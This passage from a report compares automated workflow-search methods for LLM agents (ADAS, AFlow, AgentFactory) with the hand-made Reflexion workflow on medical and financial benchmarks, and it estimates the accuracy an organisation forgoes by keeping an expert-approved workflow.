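| ADAS | 77.5 | 67.3 | 46.7 | 40.3 |
| AFlow | 79.3 | 66.8 | 45.8 | 39.8 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the better of the two searches beat Reflexion, a hand-made workflow, by 0.4 points on the medical questions and 0.2 on the financial ones. With Llama, Reflexion beat both searches. An organisation that kept Reflexion would have lost almost nothing on these tests.

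However, a better workflow structure has little room to help on exam questions, because all the information is given at once and the system only has to return an answer. An audit involves many documents, several kinds of check and people who must approve the work. Both models are also from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about structural search with current models on real audits or patient records.

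AgentFactory, the researchers' own system, scored much higher, at 86.8% on the medical questions and 78.2% on the financial ones. It searched for workflows and also trained a model on medical and financial data. In one run on FinEval, changing the workflow raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.7%, and the first round of training then raised it to 72.5%. An organisation could train its models without changing an approved graph, so the largest gain in a specialised field may not require structural search. But the training data included practice questions from the benchmarks, and few organisations would have similar questions for their own cases.

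### A rough estimate for an approved workflow

These studies suggest that an organisation whose experts have already chosen a sensible structure loses, on average, between zero and about five percentage points of accuracy by not searching for a better one. The zero comes from the medical and financial exams, and the five from choosing the best of Bai and Shi's four groups for each task. The loss could be much larger if the structure suits the task badly. Tuning prompts typically adds one or two points.

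At 40,000 requests a year, a five-point gain would mean 2,000 better decisions. The clinic can find out where it falls in this range by running a structural search offline and testing the best structure it finds on fresh requests. If the new structure is no better, the clinic has lost little beyond the cost of the search and the test. If it is five points better, the clinic can weigh that gain against the work of approving the new structure.
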